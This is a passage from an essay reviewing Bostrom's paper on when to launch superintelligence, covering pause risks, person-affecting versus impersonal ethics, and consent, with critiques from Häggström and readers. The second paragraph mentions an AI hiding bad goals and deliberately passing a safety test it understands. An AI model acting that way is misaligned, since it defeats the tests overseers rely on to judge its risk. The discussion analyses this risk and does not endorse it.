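The length of the pause depends almost entirely on Bostrom's assumptions. The two fast stages last 0.3 years and one year, so they end after 1.3 years. Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in these results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. A five-year windfall would lead to a longer pause, and without any windfall there would be less reason to hurry to the point where the pause begins.

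Access to the real system could plausibly bring a windfall of safety knowledge, but it might teach researchers less than they think if a machine can hide bad goals, as Bostrom warned in 2014. Bostrom also models safety tests, assuming that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 95% chance of killing everyone would usually fail, but one that understood the test and was trying to pass might not.

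Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go badly. It might come too early, drive research into secret or military projects, let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends, or become permanent. He thinks the safest kind is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. An international ban could last longer, but he fears that it would become permanent or that enforcing it would require something close to a world police state.

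wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has since made a similar case against pausing. The post argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, that markets are easily frightened, and that a pause would therefore probably end in an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. Investors might well lose interest. But they might also come back if the potential profits were still there, and a delay of a few decades is very different from never building superintelligence at all.

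### People who don't exist yet

All of these results assume a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is terrible because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later, so the greater loss is usually all the generations that would have followed.

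The two views can give very different dates. Take the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, for which the person-affecting answer is 9.4 years. Suppose instead that you want as many good years as possible for anyone who will ever live, and that civilisation could last a billion years. If nothing else threatened humanity in the meantime, you should wait roughly 170 years. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, you should wait about 38. (This comparison is not Bostrom's, and it ignores any benefit to the people who die waiting except that they are replaced.)

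This matters even to people who only partly adopt the impersonal view. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the same case, this would let them wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Many parents would probably accept that trade for their grandchildren, including those not yet born.

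In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he was shocked that Bostrom left out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade others that they matter. He objects that the paper lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, when challenged, retreat to saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first, because the other half may never appear.

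In a note at the top of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to include the impersonal analysis but left it out because the text was already too long. He warns that anyone who wants the best date all things considered would have to account for other important factors. In the discussion that followed, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thought it might deserve some seats in a moral parliament, and that it was worth finding out how its delegates would vote.

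This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and Bostrom had already spent years on the impersonal view. However, the surgery comparison works only on the person-affecting view, because a patient who dies on the operating table doesn't take all their possible descendants with them. Bostrom says in the paper, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a reader who remembers only that sentence will think he has made a much stronger case for speed than he has. He conceded in the discussion that people might quote the paper this way.

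### Who takes the risk, and who agrees to it

A patient also chooses surgery only for themselves, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk, and the best date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off moves the launch date earlier for everyone.

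That argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits, which some readers doubted. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment that lets them live 1,400 years, and the rest go on as before. The average gain is still so large that the simple rule allows a 77% risk of killing everyone, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for nothing. Bostrom's earlier decision to set governance aside therefore matters a lot here, because the poor have the most to gain from a launch only if somebody makes sure they receive their share.

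Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. Under the simple rule, a 97% risk of extinction is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat a lottery that deliberately kills people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. Both replies are fair, but they mean that a favourable result from the formula isn't enough to justify a launch.

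Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would reject the whole idea rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A supporter of Bostrom's calculation could say these people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström regards that as paternalism. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

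Bostrom answered that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone else can still work out the odds to help them choose. He thought the same analysis could be useful whoever ends up deciding about AI. He is right that it could help, and he says in the paper that it doesn't by itself imply support for any particular policy. But an adviser has to use the patient's own view of what life after the operation would be worth. Most people in the Blue Rose poll opposed a future without work, so many people may put a much lower value on *q*₁ than Bostrom does.
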